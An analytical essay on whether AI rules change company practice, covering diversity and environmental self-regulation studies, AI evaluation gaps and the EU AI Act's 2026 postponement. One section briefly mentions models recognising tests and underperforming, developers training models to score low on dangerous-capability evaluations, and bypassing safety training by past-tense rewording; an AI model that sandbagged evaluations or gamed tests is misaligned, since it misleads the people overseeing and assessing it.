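In *Best Practices or Best Guesses*, Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006) studied 708 private American workplaces from 1971 to 2002. They combined each workplace's annual reports to the federal government on the race and sex of its workers with a survey of when it had adopted any of seven diversity measures. Their statistical model compared each workplace before and after adoption, and controlled for national trends, the local labour force and many other factors.

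Three of the measures made someone responsible for progress: an affirmative action plan with annual goals, a diversity committee, and full-time diversity staff. Two others, training and diversity evaluations, aimed to reduce managers' bias. The last two, networking and mentoring, aimed to make women and minority workers less isolated. The table gives the change in the odds that a manager belonged to each group after a workplace adopted the measure. A dash means Kalev and colleagues found no statistically significant change.

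| Measure | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative action plan | +9% | – | +4% |
| Diversity committee | +19% | +27% | +12% |
| Full-time diversity staff | +11% | +13% | +14% |
| Diversity training | – | −7% | – |
| Diversity evaluations | +6% | – | −8% |
| Networking programme | +8% | – | −9% |
| Mentoring programme | – | +24% | – |

Only the committee and the full-time staff helped all three groups. The changes were smaller in absolute terms. In the average workplace that set up a committee, black women's estimated share of management rose from 1.4 to 1.8 per cent, and white women's from 23 to about 26 per cent. Training, evaluation, networking and mentoring also tended to work better in workplaces where someone was responsible for the results.

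Kalev and colleagues explain this with Max Weber's argument that executives who want to achieve a special goal should appoint specialists and give them authority. When a goal is everyone's responsibility, it gives way to production quotas and financial targets. Federal rules required government contractors to put someone in charge of affirmative action and to give that person "the authority, resources, support of and access to top management" needed to make the programme work. The AI ethics staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed mostly had the title without that authority.

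The figures can't show that the structures alone caused the change. An employer that became more committed to diversity might both set up a committee and promote more women, and in a before-and-after comparison the promotions would look like the committee's effect. But growing commitment might also lead an employer to adopt training, and training had no comparable effect. The category of "management" includes fairly junior managers, so the results don't show who reached the executive ranks. In *How Firms Turn Middle Managers into Diversity Leaders*, a later study covering more than 800 firms over three decades, Kalev and Dobbin again found that "paper" policies often had adverse effects, while taskforces, mentoring and targeted recruitment led by managers worked well.

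The results on federal oversight are the most relevant to AI law. Government contractors were subject to affirmative action rules, but contractor status did not by itself increase diversity in management. Compliance reviews, which about a third of contractors went through, raised the odds of being in management by roughly 8 per cent for both white women and black men. Discrimination lawsuits were followed by increases for white women, black women and black men. Contractor status also made some diversity measures work better. For example, diversity training was followed by declines for white and black women at employers without government contracts, but not at contractors.

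Kalev and colleagues cite research by Jonathan Leonard on 3,091 contractors with affirmative action plans. The contractors' hiring goals were far too optimistic and almost none of them met their goals, but setting the goals still seems to have had positive effects. A written promise can therefore change practice without being kept in full, which is a reason not to dismiss an AI developer's policy as soon as the developer falls short of it.

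### Self-regulation with and without inspectors

Environmental regulation offers a closer test of companies' promises to regulate themselves. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. They asked when facilities that committed to self-regulation improved their compliance. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and if they had committed without being explicitly threatened with sanctions. Facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through.

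One possible explanation for the different effects of threats and surveillance is that companies that volunteer are more likely to mean what they promise, while those that promise under threat may only want the threat to go away. Close surveillance then protects the sincere companies from competitors who would save money by cheating. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can draw on companies' own sense of obligation but can't replace ordinary enforcement. Their finding about poor compliers counts against the hope that a public commitment will reform the companies that most need it.

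The American chemical industry tried self-regulation with almost no outside checks. Its trade association created the Responsible Care programme in 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Favourable public opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent over the 1980s, and most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. The association made the programme a condition of membership for its roughly 180 firms. The programme had ten guiding principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them.

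*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes how little the codes bound firms. They specified activities but left each firm to set its own targets. The pollution code, for example, called for ongoing reductions in waste without specifying their size, so a firm could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each firm assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the assessment, which no outsider had to verify. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a persistent offender but had never done so.

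The programme had most of the informal mechanisms that proponents of recoupling would want. Lagging firms could be embarrassed in front of other chief executives, the codes set out new values, and thousands of meetings spread knowledge of good methods. King and Lenox compared members with non-members to see whether this was enough. They concluded that opportunism could overcome even a powerful institution of this kind, and that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions. They also identified a way such a programme can make matters worse. Without a common code, firms would respond to public pressure differently, which would help outsiders identify the poor performers. A shared code makes every member look alike, and a careless firm can cite its membership as evidence of care after an accident.

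Responsible Care doesn't prove that voluntary codes stay empty. In 2002 a defender of the programme told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002) that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes and that a mandatory security programme now required third-party verification. Lenox told the same newspaper that the industry as a whole had been getting cleaner, mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) describes how such pressure can hurt a firm through boycotts that cut revenue, lawsuits that can cost millions of dollars, and protests that make permits harder to get. The code may have become stricter, but critics outside the industry probably deserve much of the credit.

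The nuclear power industry had a stronger arrangement. Its own association inspected plants and twice passed its assessment to the federal regulator, which could then inspect for itself. In one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models falls between the chemical and nuclear arrangements. Companies sign it voluntarily and write their own safety frameworks under it, much as the chemical firms set their own targets, but the duties behind it are legally binding and the AI Office can check compliance.

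### What people inside AI companies can do

If recoupling happens in AI companies, their own safety and ethics staff will have to do much of the work. Ahlawat and colleagues regard these staff as "institutional entrepreneurs", people who try to replace an organisation's established practices with new ones that colleagues come to take for granted. They usually lack rank, so they rely on authority other than their own. Deng and others, whose earlier research Ahlawat and colleagues review, call one method "piggybacking", in which ethics staff add their own checklist to a privacy review that product teams already have to pass. Another method, "bridging", uses documents and teaching to explain an idea such as fairness to engineers.

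These methods have limits, since a concern tended to change the product only if staff could present it as a matter of regulation or quality. Ahlawat and colleagues call the result a "minimum viable ethics" and suggest that future regulation may help close the gap. A law would help by increasing the number of concerns that staff can describe as compliance, but it would do much less for concerns it doesn't cover.

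Corporate privacy work has already been through this process, and researchers disagree about the result. Some credit privacy officers with building internal audits and dedicated engineering teams that set new norms. The legal scholar Ari Waldman argues that employers constrained privacy officers so tightly that their work ended up serving corporate surveillance. Companies limited their contact with product teams, and extensive documentation replaced protection. Privacy staff had a growing body of law behind them, so a statute and a chief officer are evidently not enough if that officer has no part in product decisions.

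The 2025 studies by Horneber and by Thuis and Levina don't settle the matter for AI. Ali, Ahlawat and their colleagues interviewed ethics staff before companies faced much concrete AI regulation. In the American workplace data, by contrast, some employers also went through compliance reviews, and gains for white women and black men followed. The interviews therefore show that insiders with little regulation to back them can't force a company to delay a launch. Their employer can also reorganise their team or dismiss them.

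### Whether there is enough time

One objection is that recoupling takes years, while AI developers release new models every few months. At the agency Tilcsik studied, it had to wait until the staff changed. Kalev and colleagues estimated average effects over the whole life of a programme, within a period of three decades, so their results don't show whether the gains came quickly. By the time a company follows a testing rule in practice, the tests may suit a kind of system that nobody sells any more.

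Defenders of the view can reply that a company doesn't have to start again with each model. Once a safety lead has the power to delay a launch, they can also delay the next one, whatever the technology. The Clean Air Act and affirmative action results concern lasting arrangements like this, such as a responsible office or a regulator who keeps watching. The reply answers part of the objection, but only if the company keeps the arrangement, and AI companies reorganise often. It is more convincing for recruitment software than for frontier models. The purpose and likely harms of recruitment software stay much the same when the underlying model changes, whereas a single serious failure of a frontier model could do great damage before practice catches up with the rules.

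### What the view predicts for the AI Act

The Act includes some of the conditions under which rules came to govern practice elsewhere. Once the high-risk rules apply, a provider's quality management system must set out which managers and staff are responsible for what, and deployers must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. On the recoupling view, much will depend on whether companies take the word "authority" seriously. In those that do, compliance staff hired for the paperwork should start taking part in decisions about design and release, and after a few years they should have delayed or changed some launches.

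Progress should also be uneven. If the American workplace data are a guide, being covered by the Act will change little by itself. Practice should improve mainly at companies that put someone in charge of compliance, that an authority examines or that a claimant takes to court. Close competitors of the companies under examination should improve somewhat too, since they can expect to be next. Improvement could be visible fairly soon among providers of general-purpose models, because the AI Office has had its powers since August 2026. Nobody can inspect providers of high-risk systems under the high-risk rules until at least December 2027, so any earlier improvement there would have to come from managers who want it or customers who ask for it. Companies with a bad record under earlier laws, such as the GDPR, should be the slowest to improve.

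Empty files in 2028 would not refute this view, which makes it easy to defend for too long. A fair test would compare the same companies at two points, such as one year and four years after their duties begin, in countries where authorities actually inspect. If, by the second date, companies with a responsible and well-placed officer tested their systems no more thoroughly than those without one, and changed no more products as a result, the view would have failed under conditions that are favourable according to its own evidence. It would also be seriously weakened if companies improved only the products an inspector had asked about.

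## The view that full compliance can still fail to produce safety

Even if recoupling succeeds, and an AI developer runs every test and keeps every record the law requires, its systems could still be dangerous because the tests might look for the wrong things. On this view, regulators who concentrate on catching companies that ignore the rules may be working on the smaller problem.

### From ignored rules to ineffective ones

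Bromley and Powell's *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* gives a historical reason for this. It argues that society increasingly expects organisations to be accountable and transparent, in areas from protecting nature to raising employee morale. This puts pressure on organisations to do what their policies say. But where nobody can easily tell whether an activity serves its purpose, outsiders can usually check only that it took place. The organisation then has much more reason to carry out the activity than to find out whether it works.

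Auditing is an example. *Decoupling revisited* (Bromley, Hwang and Powell, 2012) cites Michael Power's research on organisations that actually carry out audits, setting up committees and appointing officers to handle them, although this work has little to do with their main goals. Employees keep supplying the information auditors want even when doing so makes no difference to performance or harms it.

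Bromley and colleagues looked for both kinds of gap in a random sample of 200 charities in the San Francisco Bay Area. They interviewed each charity's leader and found that 93 had a strategic plan or were writing their first one, often because a funder demanded it. Some charities never put their plans into practice. Others planned routinely but couldn't fit the planning to their existing priorities, and it was unclear whether the spread of business methods had done anything to reduce social problems. So both gaps exist, but interviews like these can't show that one has been replacing the other, a claim that rests on Bromley and Powell's reading of earlier research.

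*The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* argues that as an AI company adds compliance, legal, ethics, security and audit teams, authority over the work spreads across so many of them that actual control weakens. This remains a hypothesis, but if it is correct, a company could become less safe by complying more.

### Wijen's trade-off

In *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields*, Wijen (2014) argued that fixing policy–practice decoupling can worsen means–ends decoupling. His examples are voluntary sustainability standards, such as the Fairtrade label.

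The argument starts from three things that can make a field opaque. Many causes may interact and feed back on each other, so that nobody can say what produced a result. Organisations may work so differently that their practices are hard to compare. Outsiders may also be unable to see what an organisation does; a shopper, for example, can't tell from a banana how the grower treated the workers.

All of this makes compliance harder. A well-meaning firm may not know which of its activities matter, or may copy the wrong example, while an unwilling firm can pretend to comply. Standard-setters in such a field therefore need concrete, uniform rules, strong incentives backed by inspection, and training in approved "best practices". Uniform rules also make inspection easier.

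But the field is still complicated and varied, so rigid rules suit it badly. A rule aimed at one cause can move the problem elsewhere. Fairtrade bans child labour, but many small farmers told investigative reporters that enforcing the ban could reduce family income and make their children less likely to go to school. A rule that suits one place may also fail in another, or stop working when conditions change. Fixed fishing quotas, for example, can stop working when the fish migrate. Strict rules also prevent firms from using better methods that the rule-makers didn't think of. Loosening the rules to allow for these problems makes it easier to fake compliance.

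Wijen thought no design could remove this trade-off in a highly opaque field, but rule-makers could reduce it. They can use simulations or scenarios to look for side effects before they settle on a rule. In a very poor region, for example, this might lead them to limit children's working hours and make employers provide schooling instead of banning child labour outright. They can also choose and train participants who share the standard's goals and so need fewer detailed rules. Finally, they can combine a few universal principles with "niche" standards for different conditions. Under the AI Act, that could mean the same principles for all high-risk systems but different tests for recruitment software and surgical robots.

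Wijen did not test his theory. He noted that some studies of sustainability standards had found benefits and others little or no effect. He also limited his argument to opaque fields, so it doesn't cover athletics, for instance, where strict drug tests need not undermine fair play. Even in opaque fields, the trade-off may be less general than he suggests. He counts traffic safety as an opaque field, yet a uniform, enforced seat belt rule works well because seat belts protect people in most cars and most crashes. Much depends on whether a single precaution works in most of the situations a rule covers. That is probably true of a duty to tell people they are talking to a chatbot, but probably not of a duty to assess catastrophic risk.

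Some later evidence supports the point about uniformity. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (Athanasopoulou, Marti and colleagues, 2024) compared social responsibility projects at four multinationals, using 81 interviews and 70 documents. A mining company and a water company largely achieved their projects' goals, while another mining company and a tobacco company largely didn't. The two successful companies found out what was happening at each site and adapted their practices to it. The other two concentrated on doing the same thing everywhere.

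However, all four companies named regulation as the strongest outside pressure on them, so regulatory pressure evidently doesn't rule out adapting to local conditions. Athanasopoulou and colleagues judged success by what managers and the intended beneficiaries, or people speaking for them, reported, which is weaker evidence than measuring it directly. They also concede that consistency may help companies limit some of their worst effects, which is important for AI because preventing the worst effects is much of the purpose of a safety law.

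### The reply from Haack and Schoeneborn

Haack and Schoeneborn (2014), in *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?*, raised two objections to Wijen. The first was to the term "means–ends decoupling". They argued that Meyer and Rowan's decoupling concerns how organisations keep their legitimacy, whereas a method that doesn't work is a technical problem. They also argued that the two ideas come from incompatible theories. Meyer and Rowan drew on a tradition in which people construct their goals socially and keep revising them, often in light of the means they have. In that tradition, there is no fixed end from which the means could be decoupled.

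This matters more to sociologists than to regulators, who have a problem if a safety test misses the danger, whatever the failure is called. But it does show why companies and authorities may disagree about whether a rule has failed: "safety" covers many things, and they are still working out what they mean by it. They are less likely to disagree about narrower goals, such as keeping criminals from using a model to attack hospitals.

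The second objection is that Wijen's trade-off is static. A company that publicly promises to close the gap between its policy and its practice can become "morally entrapped", because critics can hold it to the promise. Talking with those critics may also lead the company to revise its goals. Haack and Schoeneborn conclude that policy–practice decoupling may be a stage on the way to effective governance. Their evidence includes the government agency Tilcsik studied.

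That agency did come to follow its budgeting policy, but Wijen doubted that policies achieve their purpose even when they are followed. Moral entrapment also depends on critics who can see the failure. They can complain that a company skipped a test, but if the company ran the test and it missed the danger, they may have nothing to complain about until someone gets hurt.

### A passed test and a dangerous model

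A hypothetical company is about to release a general-purpose model, and the danger is that an unskilled criminal could use it to break into a hospital's computer network. The AI Act requires the company to evaluate the model, so it gives the model 200 multiple-choice questions about computer security, having decided in advance that a score of 80 per cent would count as dangerous. The model scores 62 per cent. The company documents the result, a manager signs the report, and the model goes on sale. The company has followed its own procedure and hidden nothing, and an inspector who repeated the test would get the same score.

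Its customers, however, use the model as an agent that can run programs, search the internet and retry when something fails, none of which the test covered. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes more generally that benchmarks may leave out the tools, users and permissions that determine what a system does outside the test. A criminal could also divide the attack into small, innocent-looking requests. The model might also have recognised the questions as a test and done worse than it could.

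A competent regulator would probably reject such a crude test, and leading developers use harder ones. But a harder test can have the same flaw if customers get tools that the testers didn't have. The regulator then faces Wijen's trade-off. It could make every company run the same detailed test, which would make compliance easy to check, but the test would suit some models badly and go out of date. Or it could let each company design a test for its own model, but then a careless company could choose an easy one.

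A fixed test that tracks the danger can also stop doing so once passing it becomes a target. Suppose the next model scores 85 per cent, and the company trains it to do badly on questions of this type. The score drops to 60 per cent, but the model is as useful to a criminal as before. AI researchers call this proxy gaming, in which a system does well on a measurable stand-in for a goal while working against the goal itself. Better intentions would prevent this, but they would not have fixed the problem with the first release, where the company gamed nothing and the test was a poor measure from the start.

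Tlaie (2024), in *Using AI Alignment Theory to understand the potential pitfalls of regulatory frameworks*, treated the AI Act as if it were an AI system with a badly specified objective, and warned that developers might concentrate on meeting the Act's requirements instead of making their systems safe. Tlaie also borrowed the term "specification gaming" for behaviour that satisfies the literal wording of an objective but doesn't achieve the intended outcome. These warnings are based on an analogy and imagined scenarios, and don't show that developers behave this way under the Act.

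### Do evaluations and safety frameworks reduce risk?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, is the fullest assessment of the evidence on general-purpose AI. It describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that tests before release don't reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the real world.

In one study, researchers trained language models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models. In another study, of more than 300,000 real interactions in a medical setting, models with strong benchmark results still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers. Researchers have also got past safety training by rewording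 harmful requests in the past tense.

Bengio and colleagues call the effectiveness of developers' safety frameworks "uncertain". Twelve companies published or updated a framework in 2025, but outside checks on whether companies follow them are scarce. The frameworks also rarely state in numbers how much risk is acceptable, whereas the aviation and nuclear industries do. It was too early to say in detail how SB 53 and the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models would affect companies' practices or the actual risks.

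Evaluations have nonetheless changed what developers do. In 2025, several added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Attacks designed to get around safeguards have also been succeeding less often, although their success rate is still fairly high. It is still unknown how much these changes have reduced the risk of a serious attack.

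Bengio and colleagues covered evidence published before December 2025. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), published in July, is no more confident. It found that the dozens of governance instruments already in use "rarely measure real-world effectiveness". It also called evaluation methods underdeveloped and warned that leading systems are getting better at recognising tests and producing misleading results. Bengio also co-chairs the United Nations panel, so the two assessments aren't fully independent.

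### An excuse for ignoring the rules?

A company could use this view to justify breaking almost any rule. It might argue, for example, that skipping a required test does no harm if the test measures danger badly.

Some evidence supports a limited version of this defence. Athanasopoulou and colleagues cite research by Dick and Coule, which found that charities were more likely to achieve their aims when they could justify not following accepted but dysfunctional methods. But a charity that drops a useless procedure usually still wants what the procedure was for. An AI developer that drops a safety test saves money and can release its product sooner, so its opinion of the test deserves less trust.

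The defence also misuses Wijen's argument. He wanted firms to have room to reach the goal by other means, and a company that skips a test and does nothing in its place hasn't done that. Also, no one can find out whether a test works if companies don't run it. A developer with a better method can use it legally, because harmonised standards and the Code of Practice are voluntary and the developer can show the authorities that its own method meets the same legal requirement. It should have to produce evidence, since otherwise flexibility would bring back the empty policies that strict rules were supposed to prevent.

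### How to tell whether a rule works

To learn whether a rule works, a regulator needs a measure of the danger that doesn't depend on the required test. Counting completed reports shows only whether companies complied, because the rule requires the reports. In the hospital example, the regulator could give outside experts the model, all the tools customers get, and several weeks to try to break into a replica of a hospital network. If the experts often succeeded with models that had passed the official test, the test would be a failure, however faithfully companies ran it. The test would be measuring roughly the right thing if its results usually matched what the experts found.

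The experts would need new tasks each year that developers hadn't seen. If models kept looking safer on the official test but not on the new tasks, proxy gaming would be a likely explanation.

Even an accurate test reduces risk only if someone acts on the result. For the rule to work, companies whose models fail would have to add safeguards or hold the models back, and attackers using the released models would have to succeed less often than before. Evidence of whether a rule works should be easier to get for recruitment software. Researchers could measure how often a system wrongly rejects qualified applicants before and after the duties apply, and compare those rates with the rates for similar systems sold where the Act does not apply.

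A regulator can't wait for enough catastrophes to compare, so it would have to rely on attack exercises and on reports of smaller incidents and near misses. The number of reports would be a poor guide by itself, since it could rise after a law takes effect simply because companies had started reporting.

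## The view that rules must come later and be simpler to be followed

A company may also fail to follow a rule because the rule takes effect before anyone has worked out how to follow it. The European Commission gave this as a main reason for postponing the AI Act's high-risk rules, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments accepted it. On this view, a company that faces a deadline without standards, guidance or a working authority can do little except produce documents, so legislators who want real compliance should require less paperwork and delay the rules until those supports exist.

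### The case for delay

The legislators give their reasons for the Omnibus in the recitals that open its final text (Council of the EU, 2026). They wrote that the late standards and national authorities also threatened the effective start of the high-risk rules and could have raised costs significantly, so they no longer thought the original date of 2 August 2026 was justified.

In early summer 2026, the Act was about to require a small firm selling recruitment software to examine its data for bias, but no harmonised standard set out which measures to use or how to judge the results. A firm with a borderline product couldn't be sure that the rules covered it, because the Commission's guidelines on classification were still a draft in June, as Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026) notes. Either firm would have had to pay advisers to guess what the law meant, write its documentation based on that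 guess, and rewrite it once the standards arrived. A provider of a biometric system that needed an outside assessor could not have complied if no authority had approved one in time.

Edelman's account of how companies' own procedures come to define a law strengthens this argument. If companies had improvised their procedures in 2026, those procedures might have become the accepted way to comply before anyone wrote a better one. If most companies had broken the Act on its first day and no authority had been ready to respond, they might also have learned that they could safely ignore it.

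Supporters of simpler rules argue that paperwork takes staff time away from safety work. In a small company, the engineer who writes the technical documentation may be the only one who could test the product. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems.

Late standards don't fully explain the postponement. After EU leaders called for simpler legislation, the Commission put forward ten "omnibus" packages from February 2025 onwards, covering areas such as agriculture, chemicals and cars, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). Pressure to reduce burdens on business would probably have reached the AI Act even if the standards had been on time. Banks were relieved by the delay, as Clancy (2026) reported in June in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather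 from delay in AI act*.

The case for delay also tends to understate what companies could do. Harmonised standards are voluntary, and the Act's own requirements have been public since 2024. A recruitment firm doesn't need a European standard to find out whether its software rejects qualified women more often than qualified men. Companies could also have used international standards. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet, lists published ones on AI management systems, data quality and the treatment of unwanted bias. A company that followed them would gain no presumption that it meets the Act, but it would have learned something about its product. Documentation can also be safety work, since engineers sometimes discover a weakness when they have to write down how a system could fail. The evidence is stronger for judging companies against detailed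 requirements at a later date than for leaving them without any duty in the meantime.

### Why the standards were late

Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing the standards through a joint committee they set up in 2021. The committee works by consensus. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes participation as the widest ever in European AI standardisation, including industry, small firms, academics and campaign groups. Broad participation makes it harder for large companies to write the rules alone, but it takes time. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Shaping European Standards Supporting the AI Act*, members sent in many comments when the committee balloted two drafts internally in June 2025, and the committee had to work through them in a series of meetings.

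National members and other interested parties then comment on the draft in a public enquiry, and the members normally hold a formal vote before publication. After that, the European Commission checks whether the standard accurately reflects the Act. According to its *General FAQ*, the Commission submits the standard for listing in the EU's Official Journal only if it passes this check. The listing gives the standard legal effect.

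By October 2025 the committee was so far behind that the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC changed the procedure. They asked for a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, and they dropped the formal vote for any draft that did well enough in its public enquiry, leaving comments from the enquiry for the next version. They aimed to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. According to the law firm CMS, several committee members warned that the shortcut could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act* reports that the Commission pressed the committee to deliver the "long-overdue" standards at a meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025.

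The first of them, EN 18286, came out in July 2026, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says it "changes everything". It covers the quality management system that providers of high-risk systems must have, which means governance, documentation and control over a product's life cycle. The standard gained legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

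Most of the other standards were still unfinished in July 2026, when Portail Qualité listed those on risk management, human oversight, bias, data sets, logging, transparency and cybersecurity as under development. The committee had by then published a standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists. The German standards institute, DIN (2026), took public comments on the risk management draft until 11 November. The cybersecurity draft was due to go to public enquiry in August 2025 but didn't until May 2026, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* gives January 2027 as its planned publication date. The committee will therefore miss its target for at least these two.

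This order of publication matters for decoupling because the one standard companies can already rely on covers how they organise and record their work, while the standards that would help them decide whether a product is accurate, fair or secure come later. A company that starts now could have an excellent management system by 2027 and still know little about its product.

The timetable also leaves little room for another delay. EN 18286 was in public enquiry by mid-November 2025 and took about eleven months from then to gain legal effect. If the risk management standard moves at the same speed, it will be ready around August 2027, less than four months before the first high-risk rules apply. At that speed, a standard that entered public enquiry after the beginning of 2027 would probably arrive too late.

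### How the postponement became law

The Commission proposed the Omnibus on 19 November 2025. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), the proposal linked the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of harmonised standards and other support. That would have solved the problem of duties taking effect before the standards were ready, but it would also have given companies a reason to delay the standards. Industry representatives sit on the committee that writes them, and each month of delay could have postponed their companies' duties.

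Parliament adopted its amendments on 26 March 2026. According to the legal guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, negotiators expected a deal in late April but disagreed over how to treat products that EU safety law already covers. They reached a provisional agreement on 7 May. Two parliamentary committees approved it on 2 June by 93 votes to 4, with 15 abstentions, Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on digital omnibus gets green light* reports. The full Parliament adopted the text on 16 June in its resolution *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), and the Council gave final approval on 29 June. The regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), six days before the high-risk rules were due to apply.

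The final law sets fixed dates, so late standards will no longer automatically delay the duties. The table compares the old and new dates.

| Rule | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk rules for stand-alone systems, such as recruitment software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking of AI-generated content by systems already on sale before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
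| National "sandboxes", where companies can test new systems under supervision | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

Because agreement came so late, companies did not know for the first half of 2026 which deadline they faced. Those that trusted the original date had to keep paying for preparation, while those that correctly guessed it would be postponed could wait.

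### What the final text kept, softened and added

The Omnibus kept the main requirements for high-risk systems, from risk management to the conformity assessment. Providers that claim an exemption from high-risk status must still register their systems, though with less information. The duty to tell people they are dealing with a chatbot took effect in August 2026 as planned, and Clancy notes that it applies to banks that use chatbots with customers. Providers of systems that generate images, audio, video or text must mark the output as artificial. Only those with systems already on the market got the extra four months.

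Some of the changes mainly remove duplicated work. A deployer that has to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights can now refer to the relevant parts of its data protection assessment instead of repeating them. Small and medium-sized companies, and those that have just outgrown that category, can submit technical documentation on a simplified form. Small and medium-sized companies without links to larger ones can also meet parts of the quality management duty more simply, which the original Act allowed only for the smallest firms. According to the law, none of this lowers the standard the product itself must meet. Whether that holds in practice will depend on what the Commission leaves off the simplified form.

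The softer duty on AI literacy goes further. Under the Council of the EU text, companies need not "guarantee any specific level" of literacy in any individual. A company could probably comply by offering everyone a short online course, even if most of them learned nothing from it. The old duty was hard to enforce, but it required a result. Under the new one, an inspector can check only whether the company made some effort. Bromley and Powell expected organisations to fulfil this sort of duty without finding out whether it works.

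The Omnibus also added duties. A company can now face fines if it supplies a component for a high-risk system and fails to agree in writing what information and technical access the system's provider will get. The new ban covers systems meant to make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. It also covers systems that foreseeably produce such material without major technical modification, if the provider has not taken "reasonable and adequate" measures to prevent this.

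That ban weakens the argument that legislators must wait for standards. Companies had little more than four months to prepare for it, and they must judge for themselves which safeguards are adequate, although the recitals suggest some, such as filtering outputs and training a model to refuse requests. Failures are admittedly easier to recognise when a system undresses someone in a photograph than when a recruitment tool is unfair, because people disagree about what fairness requires. But this suggests setting deadlines according to how clear each duty is, and the Omnibus instead postponed the high-risk requirements together. A duty to keep logs, for example, is probably much easier to meet without a standard than a duty to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy.

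Raposo considers the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks Brussels mainly gave itself more time. Companies got the delay they wanted, but the rules that will apply to large providers of high-risk systems from December 2027 are not much simpler, so if they were too demanding for 2026, they will still be too demanding then.

### Systems already on the market

The high-risk rules don't apply to a system that was on the market before they took effect, unless its design later changes significantly. According to the recitals, a provider that lawfully sold even one unit before the deadline can keep selling the same type and model without new certification.

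A company that sells its first copy of a recruitment program to a European employer in October 2027 can still sell identical copies to hundreds of other employers in 2029 without a conformity assessment under the Act. A competitor that launches a very similar program on 10 December 2027 must meet all the requirements before its first sale. If the first company replaces the model that ranks applicants in 2029, and this counts as a significant change of design, it must also comply in full. A program intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody changes it. The Act's bans and other laws, such as the GDPR, apply to all of these programs throughout.

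For some products, therefore, the 16-month postponement may become a permanent exemption. Under the original timetable, a program first sold in October 2027 would have had to comply from the start. Under the new one, it may never have to, as long as its design stays the same. Companies also have an incentive to release products shortly before the deadline and then put off improvements that might count as significant changes, including some that would make the products safer.

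How much this matters depends on what counts as a significant change. Providers update software constantly, and a recruitment program left unchanged since 2027 would soon lose customers. If authorities treat replacing the underlying model as a significant change, most commercial systems will probably come under the rules within a few years. If they don't, a provider could replace nearly everything that matters in a system and keep the exemption. The recitals leave some doubt about smaller changes, because they exempt a system while its design "remains unchanged" but require full compliance only after a significant change.

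### The case against delay

One objection to the postponement is that it unfairly rewarded companies that had done nothing. A provider that hired testers and fixed its data in 2025 paid for work that its competitors could put off, and those competitors can now launch products under the exemption for existing systems. This gives companies a reason to wait the next time legislators set a deadline. The provider that prepared early may have a better product and has already done work it will need in 2027, but it gained no legal advantage from being ready.

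Delay could also weaken the staff who have to make the rules work. The August 2026 deadline gave compliance managers a good argument for testing products before launch, and they lost much of that argument when the date moved. A team without an urgent deadline is also easy to reorganise, and losing it would be harmful if Kalev and colleagues are right about the value of making specific staff responsible. Their study doesn't cover the postponement, so the loss of compliance teams is a reasonable fear but not an established fact.

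Legislators moved the date because standards and authorities were late, and the same could happen again in 2027. Agence Europe described the purpose of the June vote as postponing the duties until the necessary standards were available. By that reasoning, the duties should be postponed again if the standards on bias or human oversight are still missing. The Commission also has until 2 September 2027 to issue its guidance on monitoring systems after sale, three months before providers of stand-alone systems need it. But the legislators rejected an open-ended link between the date and the standards, and they wrote in the recitals that the Commission should have support ready in time "to avoid further delays". A second postponement would also require another proposal and another agreement between Parliament and the Council.

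The objections don't show that the August 2026 date should have stood. Providers would have faced requirements they could not interpret, and in many places no authority could have helped or inspected them. But legislators could have reduced the reward for waiting by postponing only the requirements that depended on standards and keeping simpler ones, such as naming a responsible manager, keeping logs and recording the results of any tests the company ran. They could also have reduced it by ending the exemption for existing systems on a fixed date for everyone, as they did for systems used by public authorities.

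### Signs of preparation and of erosion

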